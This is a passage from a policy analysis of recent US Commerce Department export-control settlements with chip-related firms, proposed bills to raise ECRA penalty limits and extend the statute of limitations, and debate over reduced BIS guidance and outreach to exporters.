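Coastal also supplied SMIC, though on a much smaller scale. BIS alleged that between May 2021 and May 2024 the California company sold $400,088 of polyvinyl alcohol (PVA) brushes, which chipmakers use to clean silicon wafers, to two SMIC units on the Entity List. Most sales went through distributors, but Coastal sometimes shipped directly to SMIC. The brushes, like Exyte's parts, were EAR99 items.

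According to Arnold & Porter, BIS alleged that Coastal either had no formal export compliance procedures or did not know that these sales required a licence. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) counts 18 violations. The maximum penalty was $374,474 per violation, or about $6.74 million in total. Coastal's suspended penalty of $1.7 million was 25% of that total.

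### Teledyne FLIR

Nine of the 19 violations in Teledyne FLIR's case came from mistakes in valuing US content. They involved thermal cameras that FLIR, then an independent company, exported from Sweden to China in 2017 and 2018. FLIR undervalued the cameras' American components when it applied the 25% rule. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, the company sometimes counted only the sensor instead of the whole camera kit, or left out a lens attached to the camera.

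Suppose a Swedish camera sells for $10,000 and contains an American kit worth $3,000. US content is 30% of the value, so the EAR apply. If the company counts only a $2,000 sensor from the kit, the share falls to 20% and the camera appears exempt.

The tenth charge was for evasion. In 2018, FLIR worked with a Chinese drone manufacturer on a camera system for civilian drones. The two companies negotiated a "market collaboration fee", partly to raise the product's price and bring its US content below 25%. In the example above, adding a $3,000 fee to the price would cut the US content from 30% to 23% without changing the camera. BIS ruled that the calculation did not reflect a fair market price.

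Another charge was that a Chinese subsidiary failed to keep records of how it demonstrated a $1,000 camera. The last eight charges were for camera shipments to a Hong Kong address in 2024. BIS had added the address to the Entity List that June to stop shell companies from sending goods on to Russia, and the first of these shipments came a week after the rule took effect. Teledyne, which had bought FLIR in 2021, had asked its screening software vendor whether the program would catch such addresses, and the vendor replied that it was working on the problem. A Teledyne employee discovered the shipments in February 2025.

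The company disclosed the violations itself, according to Wise, and agreed to pay $1 million. The maximum fine was at least $7.1 million, counting only the fixed sum for each charge. BIS used a slightly higher sum, $377,700, for violations before August 2018, when an older law applied. The company's fine was no more than 14% of the maximum, and less if any shipment was large enough to raise that maximum.

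### Why the fines differ so much

| Company | Value of transactions | Fine | Statutory maximum | Share of maximum | Fine divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | $252.5 million | 100% | 2.0 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | At least $95.3 million | Up to 100% | 2.1 |
| Coastal | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | $6.74 million | 25% | 4.2 |
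| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | $8.45 million | 18% | 0.5 |
| Teledyne FLIR | Not stated | $1 million | At least $7.1 million | At most 14% | Not known |

The Cadence value covers only the sales and loans to CSCC.

A penalty's share of the maximum is a poor measure of severity when a company ships cheap goods, because the fixed sum makes the maximum very large. Coastal and Exyte paid similar shares of the maximum, but relative to the value of the goods each sold, Coastal's penalty was eight times as large.

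BIS's guidelines help explain that difference. If BIS treated Exyte's self-disclosed case as non-egregious, the base penalty was at most $1.43 million, which is half the value of the goods and close to the $1.5 million Exyte paid. If BIS considered Coastal's case non-egregious, the base penalty could not have exceeded $400,088. BIS must therefore have either classed the case as egregious or raised the penalty to more than four times that amount. Coastal's penalty was one of the harshest relative to its sales, but BIS suspended all of it, so Coastal did not have to pay immediately.

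The customer's identity does not explain the differences in fines, since Applied Materials, Exyte and Coastal all supplied SMIC and their fines ranged from 18% to 100% of the maximum. Kharon found that SMIC was the recipient in almost every case it reviewed, so supplying SMIC may affect whether BIS pursues a company more than it affects the size of the fine.

The sensitivity of the product does not explain how close each fine came to the maximum. Teledyne FLIR's fine was the smallest share of the maximum, although BIS controlled some of its cameras for national security reasons. Exyte's flowmeters and Coastal's brushes needed a licence only because of who bought them.

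Self-disclosure fits the pattern of fines better. Exyte and Teledyne FLIR reported themselves and received low fines, while the Applied Materials and Cadence settlements contain no mention of self-disclosure. But Applied Materials and Cadence also exported far more, and their senior managers supported or approved sales to the restricted customer. Five cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in fines came from disclosure.

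### Audits, training and suspended bans

BIS requires Applied Materials and Cadence each to carry out two internal audits of their export compliance, work that will continue well after they pay their fines. The Applied Materials audits cover only chipmaking equipment sent to or within China. Under its settlement, Cadence must examine all its exports subject to the EAR, as well as its oversight of the Chinese subsidiary.

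Both companies must follow a model audit that BIS publishes and hand over documents on any violation they find. The settlements do not require an outside auditor, so each company will in effect audit itself. Cadence's first report is due by 1 March 2027 and Applied Materials' by 1 July 2027.

Applied Materials must also keep training its managers and employees worldwide, including those at its subsidiaries. Within a year of the order, it has to certify that it has done so and give BIS its training materials. It must maintain an anonymous hotline for employees and procedures for alerting management to suspected violations. Under the settlement, the company will "continue" all of these practices, so they may not require much change.

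The most serious threat to Applied Materials is a suspended three-year denial order. The company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad during the period of the violations, so losing its export privileges could cost it far more than the fine. BIS may activate the order if the company does not pay, or does not complete and submit its audits, on time. The settlement does not list a new export violation as a trigger.

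The orders against Exyte and Teledyne FLIR do not require audits or training. Paying the fine is a condition of Exyte's export licences. If Teledyne FLIR failed to pay, BIS could deny its export privileges for a year. BIS noted in Exyte's settlement that the company had already invested in its compliance programme, which may be why BIS imposed no further duties.

### Settlements under other rules in late 2026

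Other agencies also imposed penalties for sales or transfers to restricted foreign parties in two settlements from the second half of 2026. Overton reports that the BAE Systems case included unauthorised transfers of sensitive military data to China.

Extreme Networks sold equipment and services to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer. The Treasury and Justice departments alleged that it had failed to carry out proper compliance checks, according to Appel. The company received a non-prosecution agreement. MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case* reports that prosecutors called the agreement the first "near-miss" case under the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy. The term refers to companies that narrowly fail to qualify for the policy's most lenient treatment, in which prosecutors decline to bring a case.

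## The case for higher fines and the bills that would raise them

In March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" for people who break export controls. He was speaking at BIS's annual conference to an audience that included officials from regulated industries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says*, Lutnick complained that people had diverted American chips to China for profit, sometimes for "not that much money", and insisted that China's DeepSeek had used US chips to build its AI model.

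BIS kept that promise without a new law. It fined Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch under the existing limits, and by July 2026 Kessler was telling Congress that penalties had risen steeply. But the Applied Materials fine was the statutory maximum for the violations BIS charged. Two weeks after BIS announced that fine, Peters (2026) asked a House subcommittee to consider higher limits. He testified that the penalties in ECRA "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to create "a culture of compliance in companies".

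### Why the current limits might be too low

Peters began by saying that violators exploit the small staff of his agency, BIS, by diverting more goods and hiding their activity behind more complex international networks. If BIS catches only some violations, the fines for those have to be large enough to make up for the ones it misses.

Some simple arithmetic shows how a higher limit could help. Suppose that a company makes a 40% profit on unlawful sales, and that BIS imposes the maximum fine of twice a sale's value whenever it catches one. The sales lose money on average only if BIS catches more than 20% of them:

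Break-even detection rate = profit margin ÷ (maximum fine ÷ value of the sale)

On this reasoning, if Congress doubled the maximum fine to four times the transaction's value, BIS would need to catch only 10% of violations, rather than 20%, to get the same deterrent effect. It would not need to hire more agents.

The arithmetic depends on BIS imposing the maximum fine, which it seldom does. In 2024 it fined GlobalFoundries about 3% of the value of its shipments to a company on the Entity List. A company that expected to pay 3% could treat the fine as a cost of doing business even if BIS caught every sale.

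Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican who sponsors one of the bills, calls export control violations "national security breaches" rather than "minor paperwork errors" and says violators should "pay a price that actually hurts" (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025).

Fines like the one on GlobalFoundries support his complaint, but the higher limit he proposes would not address them, because BIS set them at a small fraction of the limit it already has. BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 when it could have fined the company at least $34 million under existing law.

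Applied Materials is a better example for Self and Peters. The company feared losing more than $1 billion a year in sales if SMIC took all its business elsewhere, and its fine was about a quarter of that. A manager who compared the two figures might have decided to risk the fine.

But nothing in the settlement indicates that anyone at Applied Materials made that comparison. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules. A company that thinks its shipments are legal does not expect a fine of any size, so a higher limit would not have directly deterred Applied Materials.

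### Fines as a reason to spend on compliance

A higher limit on fines might still have led Applied Materials to check its reasoning. Peters told the subcommittee that the right level of penalties would "incentivize investment in compliance", an argument that also applies to companies that break the rules by mistake. A second legal opinion or a question to BIS might have exposed the error in Applied Materials' "substantial transformation" checklist for a tiny fraction of the fine the company later paid.

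The size of the possible fine affects whether such checks seem worth their cost. If a $1 million audit lowers the chance of a $50 million fine by one percentage point, it saves the company $500,000 on average, half of what the audit costs. If the possible fine is $100 million, the audit breaks even.

Higher fines lead companies to spend more on compliance only if they know they are at risk. Coastal, the small supplier of brushes to SMIC, may have had no formal compliance procedures. Such a company would not have spent more on compliance just because Congress had raised the fines in a law it was not following. Large exporters with legal departments are much more likely to respond.

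### The comparison with arms exports

Peters also compared ECRA with the Arms Export Control Act, which he said allows a civil penalty of up to about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction, while the fixed sum under ECRA is about $374,000. The State Department's arms rules cover military goods, but the administration regards some dual-use items, such as advanced AI chips, as just as important to national security. That makes it hard to explain why the fixed sum for sending such a chip to a military buyer should be less than a third of the sum for a minor weapon part.

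The gap matters only for smaller transactions. Under ECRA, BIS can fine a company twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum is already more than $1.2 million for any transaction worth over $600,000. Applied Materials' completed shipments averaged $2.2 million, which allowed a fine of about $4.4 million for each. Peters did not mention any value-based limit for arms exports. His comparison therefore supports raising ECRA's fixed sum to $1.2 million, but not doubling the multiple from two to four.

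A higher limit also does not guarantee higher fines. BAE Systems' $36 million settlement under the arms export rules averaged about $346,000 per violation, less than the fixed sum BIS can already impose under ECRA. The State Department could have fined BAE far more than it did, though this is only one case.

### What the bills would change

Self introduced his bill in October 2025 with Michael McCaul, another Texas Republican. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) makes two changes to ECRA. It replaces the fixed sum of $300,000 with $1.2 million, and "twice the value of the transaction" with four times the value. The maximum per violation would become:

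The greater of $1,200,000 and 4 × V

V is again the value of the transaction in dollars. The fixed sum would apply to transactions worth less than $300,000, and four times the value would apply to larger ones.

Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 4883, in June 2026. The bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, has the same two figures and start date as the House text, so the chambers would have no differences to reconcile if both passed their bills unamended.

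Self's office describes the change as an increase from $300,000 to $1.2 million, but inflation adjustments have already raised the fixed sum to $374,474. The bills would therefore raise the limit 3.2-fold, rather than fourfold, for transactions worth less than $187,237. The increase would shrink as the value rises and level off at twofold for transactions of $300,000 or more.

Three of the settlements described earlier show the difference. The table recalculates their maximums as if the bills had been law at the time.

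| Company | Maximum under current law | Maximum under the bills | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252.5 million | About $505 million | 2-fold |
| Exyte | $8.45 million | At least $21.4 million | At least 2.5-fold |
| Coastal | $6.74 million | $21.6 million | 3.2-fold |

Applied Materials' maximum fine would double because its shipments were large. Coastal's 18 alleged violations involved brushes worth $400,088 in total, so the fixed sum of $1.2 million would apply to each violation. Coastal's maximum fine would be 54 times the value of the goods, up from 17 times under current law.

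Coastal would be unlikely to pay anything close to that. Its $1.7 million penalty was about a quarter of the maximum, and the same share of the new maximum would be $5.4 million. But BIS suspended the penalty because Coastal had limited ability to pay. For a company of that size, a higher maximum would mostly strengthen BIS's position in settlement talks.

Under the bills, a company that shipped a cheap part in good faith without the required licence could face a larger fine from BIS than a court could impose under ECRA on someone who did so wilfully. The maximum criminal fine under ECRA is $1 million per violation, and neither bill changes it. The wilful violator would still risk prison and forfeiture.

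### How the higher limits would affect settlements

Under BIS's current guidelines, the bills would directly raise the base penalty only in cases that BIS calls egregious, where the guidelines tie it to the statutory maximum. In other cases, they tie it to the value of the transaction, which the bills do not affect. The next table uses the earlier examples of ten $50,000 shipments and one $5 million shipment.

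| Upper limit of the base penalty | Ten shipments, current law | Ten shipments, under the bills | One shipment, current law | One shipment, under the bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | $250,000 | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | $1,872,370 | $6 million | $5 million | $10 million |
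| Egregious, not self-disclosed | $3,744,740 | $12 million | $10 million | $20 million |

Much more would then depend on a decision by one official, the director of the Office of Export Enforcement. Calling the ten small shipments egregious would multiply the limit on the base penalty by 24, compared with about 7.5 now. For the $5 million shipment, it would multiply the limit by four instead of two. Companies would find it harder to predict the worst outcome of a settlement.

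BIS could still fine a company more than the base penalty in an ordinary case, up to the statutory maximum, if there were aggravating factors. It could also rewrite its guidelines to increase fines across the board, but it can already do that without Congress for every case it now settles below the maximum.

### When higher fines would begin

Both bills apply only to violations committed on or after the day they become law. BIS could not use the new limits against a company for shipments it made in 2025, even if the agency discovered them in 2028. If a company's unlawful sales began before that day and continued after it, BIS would have to apply the old limit to the earlier sales and the new one to the later sales.

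The first fines under the new limits would therefore take years. BIS fined Bosch less than two years after the company's last violation, but fined Cadence more than four years after. If Congress raised the limits early in 2027, the first settlement under them might not come until 2029 or later. Companies would still have a reason to change their behaviour immediately, because the higher limits would apply to anything they shipped from then on.

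### A longer deadline for bringing cases

H.R. 8202, a separate House bill sponsored by Pennsylvania Republican Ryan Mackenzie, would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) notes that Peters urged Congress at the February hearing to make this change, and that it would match the ten-year period that has applied to most sanctions violations since April 2024.

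The case for a longer deadline is that diversion through several countries can take years to uncover and longer to prove. A longer deadline would also leave companies with less to bargain with in negotiations. Under the guidelines, a company can earn credit by agreeing to extend the deadline, but BIS would seldom need that agreement if it had ten years from the start.

A longer deadline would also raise the maximum fine, because BIS could charge more violations in a single case. Suppose a company makes one unlawful $50,000 shipment every month for ten years. Under current law, BIS could charge the last 60 shipments, for a maximum of about $22.5 million. With a ten-year deadline and a fixed sum of $1.2 million, it could charge all 120, for a maximum of $144 million. The full effect would appear only once the higher limits had been in force for a decade.

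A company would also have to defend decisions made up to ten years earlier, often by people who had since left. BIS would face the same problem, since it would have to prove what a customer was or what an employee knew a decade before.

### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 and H.R. 8202 on 22 April 2026, each by 44 votes to 0. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows that members voted on 22 measures that day, most of them about export controls, and passed six others by the same margin. The votes show that higher fines had support from both parties, but they are weaker evidence that members considered the increase a priority, since they approved everything on the agenda.

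Committee approval sends a bill to the full House but does not guarantee a vote there. In June 2026, the legislative tracker wtfvote.us still listed the committee's 44–0 vote as the latest action on H.R. 5853 on its page *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. The Senate bill had made less progress. As of July, the tracker's page *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* listed only the bill's introduction on 24 June and its referral to the Senate Banking Committee. In September, CSIS still described the legislation as pending.

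The annual defence authorisation bill was another way to pass the ten-year deadline. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members often attach smaller measures to it that would struggle to get a vote of their own. Mackenzie drafted a House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, to add the deadline to the fiscal 2027 bill.

Neither Mackenzie nor Self got his export control measure onto the list for a floor vote. Members could offer only amendments that the House Rules Committee had selected. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the committee allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others. The committee's list of proposed amendments included two by Self, one on military chaplains and one requesting a study of China's space capabilities, but not his increase in export penalties. It included none by Mackenzie.

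The defence bill then met opposition unrelated to export penalties. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the defence bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would not sign other legislation until Congress sent him the voting bill, a threat that could also have delayed a separate bill on export penalties.

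On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version the House passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text. Negotiators sometimes add measures that neither chamber voted on, so Self's and Mackenzie's proposals could still have been included in a final bill even though they were not on the July list.

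The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, including the defence bill. Supporters would have to reintroduce the measures and start over in committee. They could reuse the text and cite the 44–0 committee votes of April 2026 to argue that the measures are uncontroversial, but the higher limits would take effect later.

### Whether enforcement pays for itself

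The administration also justifies spending more on enforcement by arguing that fines bring in more than investigators cost. In April 2026, Lutnick asked a House appropriations subcommittee for nearly $152 million to fund 290 more export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* quotes him as saying that agents stop companies from breaking the rules and then, through fines, "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America".

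Peters had offered figures to support this in February testimony to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. Congress provided $87 million for export enforcement in fiscal 2025. That year's penalties, forfeitures and restitution totaled about $279 million, or 3.2 times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on two cases. Cadence's administrative and criminal fines and the case against Hansen Helicopters and John Walker account for about $249 million of the fiscal 2025 total. Without them, enforcement would have brought in about $30 million, or roughly a third of its funding. The ratio also varies widely from year to year. The $16 million in penalties for 2024 would have covered less than a fifth of an $87 million budget.

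The totals also include money the government never received. BIS suspended $49.2 million of its fiscal 2025 fines, mostly because Cadence was paying the Justice Department. Subtracting that amount lowers the ratio to about 2.6. Restitution goes to victims, so it is not government revenue either.

New agents might bring in less than the average, even if that average were reliable, because BIS presumably already pursues the largest cases it knows about and additional agents might mostly find smaller ones. To cover their cost, the new staff would have to generate about $152 million a year in payments that the government would not otherwise have received, which is more than all the administrative penalties BIS imposed in fiscal 2025. Since large cases take years, the costs would also come well before the income.

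Higher limits would make the target easier to reach, because one case like Applied Materials could bring in up to $505 million. But this argument conflicts with the one about deterrence, because if higher fines persuade companies to obey the rules, BIS will have fewer violations to punish and will collect less. Enforcement that deterred every violation would raise no money, but it would still be worth funding if it kept advanced chips and chipmaking machines away from foreign militaries.

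Treating fines as income could also influence which cases BIS pursues. A large manufacturer has money, a reputation to protect and good reasons to settle, while a smuggler working through shell companies may do more damage to national security but have no money to pay a fine. More than half of the administrative actions BIS completed in fiscal 2025 were denial orders against people already convicted in court. Those orders brought in no money, so an agency that measured success by revenue would have little reason to spend time on them.

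BIS has no direct financial incentive to choose cases this way. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires federal agencies to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless another law allows them to keep it. Most federal criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims. BIS therefore could not normally use settlement money to hire agents.

The incentive is indirect. Lutnick and Peters both cited revenue from fines when asking Congress for more money, and a year without a large settlement would weaken that request. Peters testified that BIS chooses its priorities to "maximize deterrence", and its prosecutions of people accused of smuggling AI chips are more consistent with that aim than with raising revenue. Congress could better judge which aim BIS is pursuing by asking how many unlawful shipments it stopped, as well as how much it collected.

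## The case for more training and guidance

Higher fines do not deter a company that does not know it is breaking the law. Critics of the administration's approach argue that honest companies need advice to follow complicated rules, and that BIS now gives less advice while imposing larger fines for mistakes. If they are right, some of the new fines will punish errors that a training session or a conversation with an official would have prevented.

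CSIS concluded in September 2026 that the combination makes effective compliance programmes "more critical than ever" for companies. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a November analysis by experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia, linked the burden on exporters to Commerce's emphasis on enforcement and its reduced contact with industry. It also proposed ways to keep that burden manageable.

The argument also appeals to people who care only about national security. Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, told a conference panel in November 2025 that he "would much rather" help companies comply than penalise them. By the time BIS brings a case, he said, "the national security harm has already happened", as Kharon reported. Applied Materials, for example, paid $252 million after its machines had already reached SMIC.

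### How much BIS has cut back

Rep. Gabe Amo's office states in *Bipartisan Amo-Shreve Bill Restores Support for US Businesses Navigating Complex Export Rules* (2026) that BIS cancelled its annual conference and halted its training seminars on rule changes. The cancelled conference was presumably the one for 2026, because BIS held the 2025 event in Washington from 18 to 20 March. Axelrod, duRivage and Fang (2025), in *Action Steps To Prepare For Ramped Up Export Enforcement*, described the 2025 event's two recurring themes as tougher enforcement and a closer focus on China.

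Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, was promoting a bill to restore these programmes, so he had a reason to stress the cuts. But law firms that advise exporters also describe a decline. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS engaged with the public less than usual between January 2025 and June 2026, and listed staff turnover and the long government shutdown among the causes. On that account, at least part of the decline was not deliberate policy.

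The Bureau of Industry and Security's exporter services office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, according to the bureau's annual report. That was 4,755 more than the year before, or about 15%.

This is the best evidence against the critics. BIS may have become more helpful, but companies may instead have called more often because they were confused and had no seminar to attend. The figure also stops in September 2025, so it does not cover the year in which BIS cancelled the conference.

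More importantly, an inquiry line helps only companies that know they have a question. Melissa Mannino, a former head of Commerce's enforcement and litigation division, told the same panel as Axelrod that companies often say they do not need to know about export controls because they do not make bombs. A company that believes this will not call BIS and might not sign up for a seminar, but it could hear about the rules from an official who visits its trade association or factory.

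BIS has done some outreach of that kind. Under Axelrod, it announced a programme for higher-risk universities, such as those doing Defense Department research or working with foreign universities on the Entity List. BIS would assign each one an enforcement agent as an "outreach agent", according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Important Policy Changes*. BIS does not mention the programme when discussing help for exporters in its fiscal 2025 report, so it is unclear whether the outreach continued.

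ECRA requires BIS to tell Congress each year what it has done to help exporters comply, including "specific actions" for small and medium-sized businesses. BIS covered this in two sentences of its report, giving the number of inquiries and saying that licensing officers had worked directly with companies. It listed no action specifically for smaller businesses and gave no figures for seminars or advisory opinions (written answers to a company's question about how the rules apply).

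On 13 May 2025, BIS issued three guidance documents, on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, on chips used to train AI models, and on the risks of dealing in advanced Chinese chips. In May 2026 it reminded exporters which licence requirements for advanced chips still applied. This guidance is useful to a company that sells AI servers, but it would not have helped Coastal, the supplier of cleaning brushes, or Exyte, whose subsidiary arranged deliveries of flowmeters.

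### Reported limits on contact with staff

Exporters have long relied on informal conversations with licensing officers, for example to find out why an application has stalled or what further evidence BIS wants. In June 2026, Sheppard Mullin cited reports that BIS had told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. BIS also reportedly told staff not to comment on licence applications it had put on hold in 2025.

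The evidence for a formal order is thin. Sheppard Mullin did not quote a directive, name an official or identify who had made the reports. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) stated more directly that BIS had "curtailed communications between staff and industry", but they also cited no document. They are lawyers at Gibson Dunn, which Axelrod joined after leaving government, so their views and his are not fully independent.

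A general reduction in contact is easier to believe because three law firms that regularly deal with BIS described one. Lawyers benefit when exporters worry about compliance, but they are also well placed to know whether officials return calls, and free advice from BIS would compete with their services.

The departure of experienced officials may matter as much as any instruction. Timura and Toussaint wrote that long-serving officials had left or been encouraged to leave, taking their technical knowledge with them. A new officer who is free to talk may still not know how BIS has treated a certain type of valve for the past 15 years.

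The same lawyers, citing news coverage from August 2025, reported that licence processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. BIS's own figures show little change, from an average of 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025. Both accounts can be true, because BIS calculated its 2025 average from the roughly 30,500 applications it processed, which would leave out any still on hold.

### What companies have to learn

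Export rules did not steadily get more complicated in the administration's first 18 months. Miller & Chevalier called BIS "relatively inactive" in that period, and the agency added no one to the Entity List and removed no one from it in the first half of 2026. Timura and Toussaint noted a preference for shorter, less technical rules but warned that simpler rules may cover many more transactions.

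Even with few new rules, companies could struggle to tell which rules applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters who looked up the law would have found requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters were also unsure whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance were still valid.

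#### Remote access to computing power

The rule that finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, on 19 November 2026, also set the data-centre licence threshold described earlier, which is 12 million units of processing performance for customers based in China or certain other places. Applying this threshold takes several steps.

The exporter first has to find out who the data centre's customers are, where they are headquartered and who ultimately owns them. It then has to add up the computing power those customers receive. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Suppose an operator has two linked sites in Malaysia, each providing 7 million units to Chinese companies. Each is below the threshold, but together they provide 14 million, so new chips for either site would need a licence.

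A licence can also become necessary after the sale. If a data centre lawfully buys chips to serve local banks and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, that change of use can require a licence. A manufacturer that builds the chips into a foreign server cannot use the 25% rule for US content to avoid the controls if it knows that the server will have a prohibited use.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". If BIS took its 2025 average of 62 days to decide, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026, four weeks after the rule appeared. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, two months after the rule took effect.

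Companies would normally want to talk to the agency in this situation. But BIS (2026) announced that the rule, which it will have to explain and enforce, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

The rule also shows a limit of official advice. Data centre operators could reasonably have built their businesses on BIS's 2009 opinion about cloud computing, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that opinion, and Morrison Foerster objects that BIS also made "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Companies would have less reason to seek BIS's advice if it punished them for following its published opinions.

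#### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule did not take effect on 9 November 2026, because BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027.

The rule is short but hard to apply. It extends licence requirements to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations on the Entity List or certain other US lists. The rule combines their stakes, so if one listed company owns 30% of a customer and another owns 25%, the customer falls under the rule even though neither owns a majority.

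Before the rule, an exporter could search for a customer's name and address on the published lists. Under it, the exporter has to investigate the customer's owners, and the owners of those owners. Timura and Toussaint estimate that the rule briefly brought tens of thousands more parties under US controls.

BIS introduced the rule in September 2025 with one day's notice and suspended it about six weeks later, after trade talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. In June 2026, Sheppard Mullin advised clients to check their customers' ownership before the pause ended on 9 November. BIS filed the extension on 5 November, only four days before the deadline, when a company following this advice would already have paid for the research. BIS gave no reason for extending the pause, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) tied the extension to the truce between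 the two governments.

With training, an exporter could learn to trace and add up ownership stakes, but not whether the rule will apply on 11 January, because that seems to depend on negotiations with China. BIS also postponed its response to the public comments on the rule, saying it would consider them in later rulemaking.

### Which violations guidance could have prevented

The settlements allow a rough test of the critics' argument. The table sorts six of them by the main cause of the violations.

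| Company | Fine | Main cause | Could guidance have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | $1.7 million, suspended | Ignorance of the rules | Probably |
| Exyte | $1.5 million | Ignorance of the rules | Probably |
| Bosch | $36.2 million | Technical error | Probably |
| Applied Materials | $252.5 million | Technical error | Possibly |
| Teledyne FLIR | $1.0 million | Technical errors, with one charge of evasion | In part |
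| Cadence | $95.3 million | Knowing conduct | No |

Coastal and Exyte are the clearest examples, because one warning would have covered both cases: a product that normally needs no licence may need one when the buyer is on the Entity List. The difficulty is getting that warning to the right people. A seminar in California might have reached Coastal, but Exyte's staff in Shanghai would more likely have learned the rule from their parent company in Germany.

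The rule that applied to Bosch was harder to learn. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software that went to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, or its affiliates. The products came from Germany, but the plants relied on equipment and microcontrollers made using US technology or software. A "foreign direct product" rule that BIS introduced in 2020 required a US licence for the products because they had this US connection and Bosch knew who would receive them.

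According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's small US export controls team in 2020 "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to deal with the new rule. Bosch is the best example for those who want more guidance, because the law had just changed in a way that an engineer in Germany would not have guessed. It is also a good example for their opponents, because it is one of the world's largest industrial companies and could have hired people who understood the rule.

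A published notice that the EAR contain no "substantial transformation" test might have led someone at Applied Materials to throw out the checklist. But the company was already applying to BIS for licences and could have asked in writing about the South Korean route. Its fear of losing SMIC's business also gave it a strong reason to prefer its own answer to one from BIS.

Worked examples from BIS could prevent errors like Teledyne FLIR's undervaluing of US parts, which led to nine charges. But advice on valuation would not have stopped the company from negotiating a fee partly to bring a camera below the 25% limit. Ignorance did not cause its later shipments to a restricted address in Hong Kong either, since Teledyne had already asked its software vendor about such addresses.

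Cadence needed no seminar to be wary of a customer whose name its own employees treated as a sensitive subject.

How far the six fines support the critics, by value, depends mostly on Applied Materials. It and Bosch account for about $289 million of the $388 million total, so three-quarters of the money came from companies whose main fault was a technical error. But most of the $289 million is Applied Materials' fine. If guidance would not have changed what that company did, the fines that guidance might have prevented come to about $40 million, or 10% of the total.

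More importantly, the slowdown cannot have caused any of the six companies' violations. All of them took place before Trump returned to office in January 2025, when, by the critics' own account, BIS was still doing more to help exporters. If the slowdown is causing violations now, the fines will probably not come until 2027 or later.

The cases also show that companies made expensive mistakes despite the earlier level of outreach. Settlements can't be used to count the mistakes that outreach prevented, because they leave out companies that attended a seminar and then applied for a licence. To measure that effect, BIS would have to compare the later records of companies that received training with those of similar companies that did not.

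Publishing settlements is a form of guidance. Any manufacturer can now read BIS's reasoning in the Applied Materials order, but the order came about four years after the last shipments. An advisory opinion on the same question would have cost other companies nothing and could have reached them before they made the same mistake.

### What small companies face

Large companies can buy most of the help that BIS has withdrawn. If a legal review of sales to a restricted customer cost $50,000, it would have equaled 0.04% of the value of the transactions in Applied Materials' case, but 12.5% of everything Coastal sold to SMIC over three years. That is possibly more than Coastal made in profit on those sales.

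A small company may also have nobody whose job is to read new rules. Timura and Toussaint observed that the Affiliates Rule was especially hard on small and medium-sized businesses without sophisticated compliance programmes. Unlike a multinational, which can have a team research its customers' owners overnight, an exporter with 20 employees may learn of the rule only after shipping its goods.

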